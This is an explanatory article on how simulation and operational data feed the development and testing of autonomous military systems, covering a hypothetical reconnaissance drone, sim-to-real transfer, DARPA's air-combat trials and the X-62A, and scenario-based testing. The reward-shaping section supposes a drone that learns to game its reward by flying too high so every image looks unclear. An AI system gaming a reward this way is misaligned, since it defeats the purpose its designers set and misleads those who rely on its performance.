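# Simulation and Operational Data Feedback in Developing and Reviewing Autonomous Military Systems

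## What the loop between simulation and operations is

An autonomous military system is a military machine or program that, once activated, selects some of its own actions without further human input. Such systems include aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and pure software, and many carry no weapon. Developers train and test them largely in simulation, by running a computer model of the system, its surroundings and its opponents. Once a system enters service, its sensors and logs record what happens during operations. Simulation and operations form a loop when engineers use those records to train a better version of the system and to correct the simulator in which they will test that version.

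The loop matters because software changes much faster than the machines that carry it. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) contrast platforms that armed forces buy over decades with AI models that have to change within days or hours. They argue that in Ukraine, quick software changes can influence battlefield outcomes within months. The institute is looking for defence partners, so it may overstate the urgency, but the difference in timescales is real, since an airframe can last for decades and an opponent can change their camouflage in a week.

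An invented example is a small, unarmed reconnaissance drone. An operator outlines an area on a map, and the drone plans its own path over that area, turning back for a second look when an image is unclear. A recognition model, a program trained on labelled pictures, examines the camera images. When it finds a vehicle, the drone marks it on the operator's map with a label such as "truck" or "tank" and a confidence score. The operator looks at the image and decides what, if anything, to do.

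### Autonomous, remotely piloted, armed

An autonomous aircraft receives a goal and works out some of the steps itself, whereas a person steers a remotely piloted one from a distance. *LAWS* (Bruzzone, Franzinetti and colleagues, 2018) quotes a UK Ministry of Defence definition that requires an autonomous system to understand a higher-level intent and choose among alternative courses of action without depending on human oversight, though a human may still be watching. The ministry adds that the overall activity of such an aircraft will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be. This explains much of the difficulty in testing, because nobody can list in advance every turn the drone will make. Testers therefore have to put it in many situations and observe what it does.

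The boundary between remote operation and autonomy is not sharp. Bruzzone and colleagues point out that even a remotely operated vehicle needs some autonomy, because the radio link delays the operator's commands. It makes more sense to ask which functions a machine performs by itself than whether the whole machine is autonomous.

Autonomous weapons are a narrower category. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

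Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on the orders for its use as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under that rule the Altius operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of policy could make it an autonomous one without any change to its code.

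The reconnaissance drone is an autonomous military system but not an autonomous weapon, because it has nothing to fire. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the directive that contains the US definitions, applies to weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The drone's mistakes can still kill, since an operator may call in a strike based on a wrong label. If someone connected its marks to a missile battery that fired on each of them, the drone and battery together would select and engage targets, even though the drone itself had not changed.

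These definitions date from 2023 and may change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump told the department in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

### What is real and what is simulated

The military classifies simulation exercises by whether the people and systems in them are real. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction on testing military systems under realistic conditions, defines "live" as real people operating real systems, "virtual" as real people operating simulated systems, and "constructive" as simulated people operating simulated systems. In a live exercise, the drone flies over a training range where soldiers drive real trucks. In a virtual one, an operator at a console supervises a simulated drone. A constructive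 run simulates the operator too, so it can repeat for hours without anyone present. Many exercises mix the three.

The vocabulary classifies people and equipment, and an autonomous system fits it awkwardly. The drone's recognition software is not a simulated person, and engineers can test the same software that will run on the drone in a simulated world, which they call software-in-the-loop testing. The simulator draws what the camera would see from the drone's current position. The software processes that image and issues a steering command. The simulator then calculates where the command would take the drone and draws the next image, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the drone's actual computer instead of an office machine, and sometimes also uses the drone's actual sensors.

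The second arrangement catches faults that the first cannot. Suppose the camera delivers 30 images a second, one every 33 milliseconds. The recognition model needs 20 milliseconds per image on a powerful office computer, and every test goes well. It needs 50 milliseconds on the drone's small processor, so it can handle at most 20 images a second and has to skip a third of the camera's images. Only a test with the real processor reveals this. Sofia and colleagues describe a progression from software to hardware to the complete system in the loop, and finally to trials in the real world. They add that results from the cheap early stages have to remain predictive of results from the expensive later ones, a condition that is hard to meet.

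### Training, testing and reviewing

Training, testing and review use the same simulators, and discussions of "simulation" often confuse them. In training, engineers use simulated experience to change the model. For example, they show the recognition model thousands of synthetic (computer-generated) images and adjust it each time it mistakes a tractor for a tank. In testing, they use the simulator to measure the model without changing it. In a review, analysts reconstruct a mission to find out why the system acted as it did and what it might have done under different orders. Bruzzone and colleagues present an immersive simulator of this kind, in which staff supervise and review joint operations by several air and ground vehicles amid a chemical, biological or nuclear hazard.

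A flight simulator for human pilots has the same three roles. Students learn in it, examiners grade them in it, and accident investigators replay crashes in it. An exam should not repeat the exact exercises a student rehearsed the day before, and software should not be tested on the data used to tune it. Developers therefore use a tuning set to adjust a model during training, while someone else withholds a separate, independent test set from them and uses it only to judge the finished model. Under the Department of Defense's testing instruction, each programme's manager is to appoint a trusted agent who helps identify the datasets for independent tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

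The uses also require different things from the simulator. Training scenes can be odd or exaggerated, because variety helps a model learn. A test meant to produce a success rate needs scenes in roughly the proportions the system will encounter in the real world. A review needs to recreate a particular event, including the weather and radio interference at the time. A simulator that is good enough for training may be useless for testing and review.

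### Verification, validation and accreditation

Deciding whether a simulator is good enough involves verification, validation, and accreditation. The official US definitions are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification checks whether a simulator does what its developer specified. Validation checks whether it represents the real world accurately enough for a specific intended use. Accreditation is an authority's official decision that people may use it for that purpose.

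A simple journey planner shows how verification, validation and accreditation differ. Its designer specifies that it should assume the car travels at the speed limit all the way. For a 12-kilometre road with a limit of 60 kilometres an hour, the program calculates 12 minutes, as specified, so it passes verification. At half past eight in the morning, the drive takes 30 minutes because of traffic, which the specification leaves out. The planner therefore fails validation for planning a commute, and debugging won't help because the program has no bug. At three in the morning the drive takes 13 minutes, so the planner may be adequate for scheduling night deliveries. A delivery firm that approves it for night rounds and forbids it for the morning has, in effect, accredited it.

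Likewise, calling a drone simulator "validated" means little without specifying what it is validated for. A simulator may represent open farmland in summer well and a bombed town in winter badly. The Department of Defense therefore has the accrediting authority approve a simulator only for the intended part of the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. The term "validation dataset" can mislead, because many official documents use it for the tuning set, which has nothing to do with checking a simulator against reality.

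### Why militaries simulate, and why they also fly

The first reasons to test autonomous systems in simulation are safety and cost, because a simulated crash hurts no one and costs nothing. Bruzzone and colleagues observe that testers can try out a tank on a range from a safe distance, but that this is harder with a weapon that picks its own course.

Rare events are a stronger reason to use simulation. If low sun, dust and a failing camera coincide once in 1,000 flight hours, a unit would have to fly 10,000 hours on average to encounter that combination ten times. At five hours a day, that would take one drone about five and a half years. A hundred simulated drones running at ten times real speed cover the same flight time in ten hours. Engineers can also start every simulated run with all three conditions present. They still need real flights to find out how often the conditions coincide,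 because the simulator cannot supply that rate.

Opponents do not make their jammers and vehicles available for trials, so testers use surrogates, either physical stand-ins or computer models built from intelligence. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, under the Department of Defense's rules on simulators. The opponent's forces are the part of the simulated world that matters most in a fight, but the simulation's builders have had the least chance to measure them.

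Makers and users of lethal autonomous weapons can answer accusations of negligence with empirical evidence from live trials as well as simulation. Bruzzone and colleagues, who develop simulators, overstate the case when they call simulation the only empirical way to do so. The Department of Defense requires operational testing in realistic conditions, with trained operators and a system representative of the one that troops will receive. US law allows a waiver for one especially costly kind of trial, which attacks a combat-ready system with live threats or fires a weapon at realistic targets. Even then, the substitute must combine tests of parts and subsystems, accredited simulations and, where appropriate, data from combat.

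The reason for this insistence is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world. If engineers train the drone in a simulator whose shadows are wrong and then test it in the same simulator, the drone scores high because the training and the test share the same error. More runs will make the misleading score more precise without revealing the error.

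### Once round the loop

The drone's developers first build a simulated countryside with roads, weather and vehicles. They train the recognition model on synthetic images from it and whatever real photographs they have. They then stop training the model and test it, first in software, then on the drone's own processor, then on a test range. In the simulated tests, the model finds 95 of every 100 trucks. Testers find nothing concerning in the range trials, and the army fields the drone.

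The drone's missions now produce data, which consist of sensor recordings, system logs, records of the operator's actions and reports of the outcome. After a month, analysts review a sample of the video by eye and count 200 trucks. The drone marked 140 of them, or 70 per cent. Of the 60 it missed, 45 were under camouflage nets. People have to find the missed trucks because the drone's log has no entry for a truck it did not detect.

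The developers find that the simulator draws nets as flat green sheets, without the gaps and broken shadows of real ones. They correct the nets and then run the old model, unchanged, in the corrected simulator. If the repair is right, the old model should now do badly there too, at about 70 per cent. When a simulator reproduces a known failure, developers have some reason to trust its results about failures nobody has met yet. The Department of Defense prescribes a similar cycle, which it calls "model-test-validate and fix", to feed test results back into simulations. Its definition of live data covers combat as well as tests, and Ukraine has set up a platform for turning such data into training material.

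Next the developers add recorded and new synthetic images of netted trucks to the training data and retrain the model. They test this second version on recordings held out of the training and on the old scenes without nets, since learning to see through nets may have made the model worse at something else. Sofia and colleagues hold that every update, retraining run or change of sensor calls for fresh evidence of this kind.

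Conditions continue to change after the second version is deployed, for example when the opponent buys different nets or winter comes. Engineers call this drift when it makes earlier training data or test results less representative. Under the US testing instruction, programme managers decide in advance what will trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission.

In the retraining described so far, engineers make a new version of the model from new data and can test it before it goes to the field. In on-board learning, the model itself changes while the system is in use. This differs from ordinary adjustment, such as the drone picking a new path around a storm, which leaves the model unchanged. Sofia and colleagues argue that defence systems will need on-board learning because units under jamming may have no link to a distant data centre. They also acknowledge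 that continual adaptation poses assurance problems beyond those of a fixed model. Retrained drones can all carry copies of one tested model, whereas ten drones that learn on board may leave in the morning with the same model and return in the evening with ten different, untested ones.

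## Training in simulation and transfer to real vehicles

The reconnaissance drone's recognition model has to distinguish trucks from tanks, and its flight software has to choose a path over the area that the operator outlined. Engineers can train both in simulation, using different methods, but either can fail when used on a real drone.

### Learning by trial and reward

A program can learn behaviour, such as choosing a path, through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives points for the results and gradually favours the actions that bring more points. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) sets out the standard terms. The agent is the learning program, the state is the situation at a given moment, an action is a choice open to the agent in that state, and a reward is the points that follow. A policy is the rule that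 picks an action for each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most points over time.

For the drone, the state could include its position, its battery charge and the squares of the map it has already photographed. Its actions are to turn left, turn right or fly straight on. Engineers might award one point for each square it photographs clearly for the first time and deduct 100 for a crash. At first the drone flies almost at random and crashes often, so this stage of training is practical only in a simulator.

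A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate of how many points each action in each state will eventually bring, and corrects that estimate after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best estimate for the next state − old estimate)

Suppose the current estimate for turning left at a wood is 4 points. The drone turns left, earns 1 point for photographing a new square, and reaches a position where the best action has an estimate of 10 points. With a discount of 0.9, which makes later points count slightly less than immediate ones, the turn now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 10, to 4.6. The agent repeats this over many simulated steps, and sometimes has to try actions with low estimates in case those estimates are wrong. A real flight has far too many possible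 states for a table of estimates, so developers use a neural network to approximate the table.

An agent may earn rewards too rarely to learn from them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes the agent that came second in a 2020 contest of simulated air combat run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second in fights of up to 300 seconds, so one fight could contain 15,000 actions. The simulator awarded points only while the aircraft was close to its opponent and pointed almost exactly at it, which an untrained agent might never achieve. The team therefore added intermediate rewards based on expert knowledge, a technique known as reward shaping.

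Shaping speeds up learning, but the agent then learns to do whatever the engineers chose to reward. If they gave the drone an extra point each time it looked again at an unclear image, it could learn to fly too high on the first pass so that every image was unclear. A perfectly accurate simulator would not prevent this, because the mistake is in how the engineers assigned the points.

### Learning from synthetic images

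To label real photographs for the recognition model, a person has to draw a box around each truck and type "truck". A program that generates synthetic images places the truck in the scene, so it can supply the label automatically and without error. It can also produce views that nobody has managed to photograph, such as a particular vehicle in snow at dusk.

The simulator labels its images correctly, but the images may be unrealistic. The drone found 95 per cent of trucks in simulation and only 70 per cent in service, mainly because of the simulator's flat green nets.

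### Perception, planning and control

That drop is an example of the sim-to-real gap. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap according to an autonomous system's perception, planning and control functions.

The sensors a system uses to perceive its surroundings may work worse on a real vehicle than in simulation. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that was trained to right itself after a fall. The real drone recovered, but it differed most from the simulation in how far it drifted. The paper attributes this mainly to the drone's optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from the way the ground moves across an image and can become very unreliable in some real conditions.

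A system trained in simulation can become overconfident in plans that depend on predictable surroundings, because simulated worlds tend to be more predictable than real ones. If trucks in the simulation stay parked, the reconnaissance drone may learn to leave a vehicle it can't identify for later, by which time a real crew could have heard the drone and driven away.

Control means carrying out the plan by steering, accelerating and braking. Noorani and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that runs smoothly in simulation but struggles to stay upright in mud.

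When a real vehicle fails, it may be hard to tell which function is at fault. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), early flights of a simulator-trained aircraft went badly, and the cause could have been either the controller or the perception of the target. The researchers substituted a virtual target to remove the perception problem, and the aircraft then flew much as it had in simulation, which showed that control had transferred. These flights also showed that a simulator can omit a situation because of when its designers choose to end a run. Every simulated run had stopped when the aircraft reached the target, but the real aircraft kept flying, and in several runs it turned sharply to find the target again.

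### Three remedies and their assumptions

The most obvious remedy is a more faithful simulator. To model the vehicle itself, engineers can use system identification, which means measuring how the real machine responds to commands and setting the simulator's constants to match. *E2E-Fly* (2026) combined this with corrections for delay, models of sensor noise and some random variation. The simulated and real drones then responded almost identically to the same commands, and policies trained in simulation performed nearly as well in flight. This approach assumes that engineers can measure the vehicle and its surroundings, and that neither changes much afterwards. Engineers can easily measure a drone in a laboratory but would struggle to do the same for an opponent's new jammer.

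Another remedy is domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many different simulators rather than searching for the single correct one. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies features such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. For example, if engineers don't know exactly how much the drone will weigh with its field equipment, they might train it at random weights between 1.8 and 2.2 kilograms and in winds from 0 to 10 metres per second. A policy that flies well across that whole range should also fly well at 2.07 kilograms in a wind of 6 metres per second.

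Randomisation relies on the assumption, stated in *Learning When to Stop* (2026), that the real world falls somewhere within the range of simulated worlds. If a unit fits a heavier battery that brings the drone to 2.6 kilograms, the drone is outside the range it was trained on. A less visible failure occurs when engineers randomise the wrong thing, because randomisation covers only the kinds of variation someone thought to include. Varying the shade of green on the flat camouflage nets, for example, would never produce a net with gaps in it.

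Domain randomisation can somewhat reduce performance. A policy trained to cope with every wind may fly too cautiously on a calm day. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes domain randomisation as quick and fairly easy, but notes that its policies tend to do worse in the real setting than policies adapted to that setting.

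Adaptation uses a limited amount of real data. For images, a program can transform synthetic pictures to look more like real ones while keeping the vehicles and their labels in place. For movement, engineers can compare real flights with simulated ones and adjust the simulator. If a drone drifts two metres further downwind than predicted, they shift the range of simulated winds and train it again. Adaptation works only if engineers can collect data where the system will operate, or at least if that place does not differ too much from the simulator. A delivery company can usually collect such data, but an army often can't until the fighting starts, so records of real missions are very valuable.

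### TIAMAT and the argument over fidelity

Noorani and colleagues think these remedies share a weakness, because they typically assume a small gap and even the best simulators leave a large one. Their paper describes a DARPA programme called TIAMAT (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies), which tries to train systems for places that nobody has modelled well. One of the four authors works at DARPA and the other three at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which did the work with DARPA funding, so the paper presents the sponsor's case for the programme.

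They object to relying on fidelity mainly because learning in a detailed simulator takes very long, while the US Air Force plans its air operations in a 24-hour cycle. If building an accurate model of a town and training in it takes three weeks, the system will not be ready for a mission there the next day. They also argue that a system can overfit to a detailed simulator, learning quirks of the simulated physics that do not exist in the real world. They cite a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, in which robots trained to navigate in a lower-fidelity simulator transferred better to reality.

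TIAMAT therefore trains a system in many crude simulators and a few detailed ones. The programme connects them through "semantic anchors", concepts that stay the same while appearances change. Doors differ in shape, colour and handle, for example, but all give access to somewhere. An agent that has met doors as coloured squares in a grid world, flat panels in a simple house and hinged objects in a physics simulator might learn what a door is for, and so cope with a real door unlike any of them. The programme also aims to use experience from real environments to improve the crude models.

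The planned tests will measure how quickly a system adapts. In a simulation-only phase, teams will have an hour to explore indoor and outdoor environments they have never seen, and will then receive a new task. In the final phase, a four-legged robot will go to an undisclosed location, where teams will have eight hours to practise. A matching simulation will let the organisers measure the difference between simulated and real performance. A separate challenge will use autonomous racing cars.

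The idea is plausible, since people transfer concepts this way all the time, but in 2025 it was still a hypothesis. The paper describes approaches from university and industry teams but reports no results. It also leaves open how to choose anchors that stay the same, which is hard in war because people deliberately break such regularities, for instance by making a truck look like a bus.

The case for simulator fidelity is strongest for fast vehicles. Pope and colleagues used an open-source model of how an F-16 fighter responds to its controls, and criticised earlier air combat research for using simulators that often bore little resemblance to real applications. Gorton and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues, in an earlier survey, considered realistic scenarios and simulations more important for autonomous air combat than elaborate learning models. If the simulated aircraft can turn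 more tightly than the real one, the agent will learn manoeuvres that the real aircraft cannot fly, even if it learns concepts shared across simulators.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) presents a training environment, built in fewer than 300 lines of code, that reproduces the F-16's flight dynamics but keeps sensors and scenery very simple. Search, an Air Force test pilot, doubts that results from small-drone simulators apply to fighters, because the speeds and manoeuvres differ so much. But he calls accurate replication of sensor performance "a losing strategy" when software and sensors change so quickly.

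It seems most sensible to simulate a vehicle's own physics accurately, since it can be measured and changes slowly. Terrain, sensor performance in bad conditions and the opponent's behaviour are harder to measure and change faster, so training on many variations of them is more useful than trying to simulate them accurately.

### What recent drone experiments measured

Experiments with small drones support part of this. Most of them test zero-shot transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation flies a real vehicle without further training. *GzDRL* (2026) flew a real quadrotor along nine different paths with an average position error of about 20 centimetres. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) first tested its policy in a second simulator with more detailed flight dynamics and an independent flight controller. Across 100 flights there, the drone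 came at worst about 10 centimetres too close to an obstacle, which suggested a safety margin to add in training. A real drone then reached all 12 of its goals, keeping clear of obstacles on 11 of the 12 legs and coming up to 8 centimetres too close on the other. Testing in a second simulator takes little effort and can reveal behaviours that work only in the first.

In both experiments, cameras around the room tracked the drone and supplied its position. This is a reasonable way to test control on its own, but it removes much of the perception problem. Drones that have to rely on their own cameras do less well. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a drone flew through a moving gap in 99.3 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs and in eight of 10 real flights. Ten flights are too few to estimate the real success rate precisely,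 but if it were 99.3 per cent, only about one in 500 sets of ten flights would include two or more failures. The researchers point out that the camera loses sight of the gap just before the drone passes through it. A version of the policy that received full information about the gap lost less performance in transfer.

Photorealistic simulation helps prepare camera-guided vehicles for the real world, but only partly. *GaussFly* (2026) reconstructed real rooms as detailed three-dimensional scenes and trained a drone to navigate in them by camera. The real drone succeeded in 80 per cent of flights in the room it had trained on and 65 per cent in a room it had never seen. That drop came from moving between two indoor rooms, a much smaller change than an army should expect between training and deployment.

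The choice of measure affects how good transfer looks. In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor carrying a hanging load flew two test tracks, and its top speeds came within 6 per cent of the simulated ones, but its times were further off. A single loop took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 in reality, or 37 per cent longer, which the paper treats as a slight discrepancy. Two loops took 2.87 seconds in simulation and 3.14 in reality, or 9 per cent longer. Success rates can mislead too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that policies with equal success rates may differ greatly in robustness and that some failures matter much more than others. For example, a drone that turns back when it fails is safer than one that hits someone, even if both complete 80 per cent of their flights.

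### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

Air combat is the best-documented military case of transfer from simulation. DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 and chose the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. Pilots must master the basic manoeuvres of a dogfight before they move on to more complicated missions. A dogfight also suits an experiment because it has clear rules and a clear winner.

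The AlphaDogfight Trials came first, in August 2020, to reduce risk before any real aircraft flew. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Pope and colleagues' agent, which placed second, also won all five of its fights against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. It consisted of three separately trained policies, each suited to different situations, and a fourth that switched between them.

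These were achievements in control and tactics, but the simulator made perception trivial. At every step it gave the agent, without sensor noise, the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining "health", most of which a human pilot has to work out by looking.

In December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations flew different agents over several days, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA said that skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft saved a year or more. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said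 were to be expected. DARPA's announcement did not describe these differences, though outsiders would learn more from them than from the fact that the flights succeeded.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. The total does not separate corrections for the sim-to-real gap from new features and ordinary repairs, but it shows that the developers kept revising the software between flights rather than moving a finished agent from the simulator to the jet.

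In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots could independently switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* adds that the Pentagon did not say who won when it announced the fights in April 2024. It also reports that the team developed ways to train agents to obey safety limits and combat training rules, and to test whether they did. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet.

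The flights are strong evidence that a policy learned in simulation can control a full-size fighter through violent manoeuvres, after much correction and with a human ready to intervene. They provide much less evidence about combat. Search notes that the X-62A flights involved no real-world sensors, no contested environment such as jamming, no uncooperative opponent and no missions beyond air-to-air fighting. The agent received the opposing aircraft's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second, some of it wrong. The programme thoroughly tested the sim-to-real gap in control, but it tested planning only under friendly rules and hardly tested perception.

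Search estimates that ACE took tens of millions of dollars and years of work by hundreds of specialists. Each team went through software-in-the-loop testing, then hardware-in-the-loop testing and further simulation, before it flew. One team flew a new type of algorithm within six months, which he considers fast. The Air Force was planning more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft and could not repeat this process for each new version of their software.

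### Live sensors and uncrewed aircraft

Later programmes have worked on what ACE left out, including ways to limit the damage a badly transferred policy can do. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software installed on the X-62A that modifies commands that would take the aircraft past a safety limit. The software passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human gave the commands in these tests, so the result supports the safeguard but does not show how an AI agent would behave with it.

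The first serious test of perception came in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which an agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to make 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) explains that earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information. Engineers use simulated inputs to isolate one problem at a time because real sensor data are ambiguous and incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

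The flights closed an important part of the gap, but probably less than the headlines suggest. The sensor pod tracked the T-38 and passed its data to the agent, so the agent did not have to find an aircraft in a raw image. Lockheed Martin, which makes both the pod and the agent, does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 27 intercepts. There was one target, with no report of jamming or decoys.

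Other work has moved AI agents from a one-of-a-kind aircraft to a standard F-16. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 converted under a programme called VENOM. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. Ground tests and simulation had been under way since 2024, and the converted jets started airworthiness flights only a month before the agent took control (Smith, 2026).

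DARPA will use these aircraft in its AIR programme, which covers multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as now routine. At longer range the opponent appears only as a faint, intermittent signal, which makes perception and planning much harder, and lessons from the dogfights may not apply. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

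The Air Force is buying aircraft without waiting for the answers. Kendall said that the success of ACE contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the service awarded contracts for producing the first of these jets and for the software that will fly their missions. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* reports that the service was still choosing its mission software supplier on 28 September.

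Published tests of these aircraft combine real and simulated elements. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors that draws on Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a YFQ-44A prototype fired a live missile at a digital target in July 2026. The aircraft's software received the target data, and a human operator authorised the shot. Such a test can show that the aircraft releases a missile safely and that the chain of authorisation works, but not whether the aircraft would recognise a real target, because the target was simulated.

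In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight, and the uncrewed jet worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the software. The Air Force plans to use the flight data for further software integration and developmental testing. Outsiders have no comparable data, so they cannot tell how closely the aircraft's behaviour matched its simulations.

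## Testing in simulation: finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Once developers stop training the reconnaissance drone's software, testers want to know in which situations it fails and how often it will fail in service. Engineers need the first to fix the drone, and a commander needs the second to decide whether to rely on it. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate goals. These goals need different methods. A tester looking for failures should make the simulated world as difficult as possible, but estimating how often they occur requires scenes that appear as often as they would in service, or a correction for the difference.

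*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test as a subject, an environment, a task and an oracle. Here the subject is the drone's software, the environment is a simulated valley with trucks in it, and the task is to photograph the valley. The oracle is the rule for judging whether the drone behaved correctly. A rule such as "stay at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle" is easy to check, but "look again at unclear images" is much harder because someone has to define "unclear" and decide how long the drone may spend looking. Birchler and colleagues note that people still have to help judge safety and quality because no fully automatic method exists.

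### Generating and combining scenarios

To generate scenarios, testers list the factors that might affect the drone and a few values for each. The simulator picks one value for each factor and fills in details such as where the truck stands. Testers can also start from a real flight. Surrealist, a tool described by Birchler and colleagues, rebuilds recorded drone flights in simulation and uses them to look for harder cases.

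The number of combinations grows quickly. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations, and ten such factors give 59,049. Combinatorial testing reduces this by covering every combination of any two factors, or any three, instead of every combination of all of them. For the drone, nine runs cover all the pairs:

| Run | Light | Weather | Truck's cover | Drone's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
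| 1 | Noon | Clear | None | 50 m |
| 2 | Noon | Rain | Trees | 100 m |
| 3 | Noon | Dust | Net | 150 m |
| 4 | Low sun | Clear | Trees | 150 m |
| 5 | Low sun | Rain | Net | 50 m |
| 6 | Low sun | Dust | None | 100 m |
| 7 | Dusk | Clear | Net | 100 m |
| 8 | Dusk | Rain | None | 150 m |
| 9 | Dusk | Dust | Trees | 50 m |

For example, a net appears once in each kind of weather, once in each kind of light and once at each height. If the drone always misses netted trucks in the rain, the failure will show up in run 5.

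*TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes most failures depend on only a few factors. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites earlier research which found that software failures typically involve one or two parameters and generally fewer than six. That research concerned software in general, and a recognition model may respond to subtler combinations of light, texture and angle. The table never combines low sun, dust and a net, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three. Covering every combination of three factors would take 27 runs, still only a third of the total.

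Combinatorial testing also lets testers measure how thorough they have been. For ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code the tests have run. That figure means little for a neural network, which runs essentially the same code on every image. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested adequately.

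### Searching for failures

Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next one. Testers need a score that shows how close the drone came to failing. Suppose the drone marks a vehicle when its confidence is at least 50 per cent, and testers use that confidence as the score. In 20 random scenes containing a truck, the scores range from 68 to 97 per cent. The drone has not failed yet, but scenes similar to the lowest-scoring one, in which the truck is half in shadow at the edge of a wood, may produce a failure. The search program keeps the five lowest-scoring scenes, changes each one slightly by lowering the sun or moving the truck, and runs them again. The lowest score is now 59 per cent. After a few more rounds it falls to 46 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the drone misses the truck.

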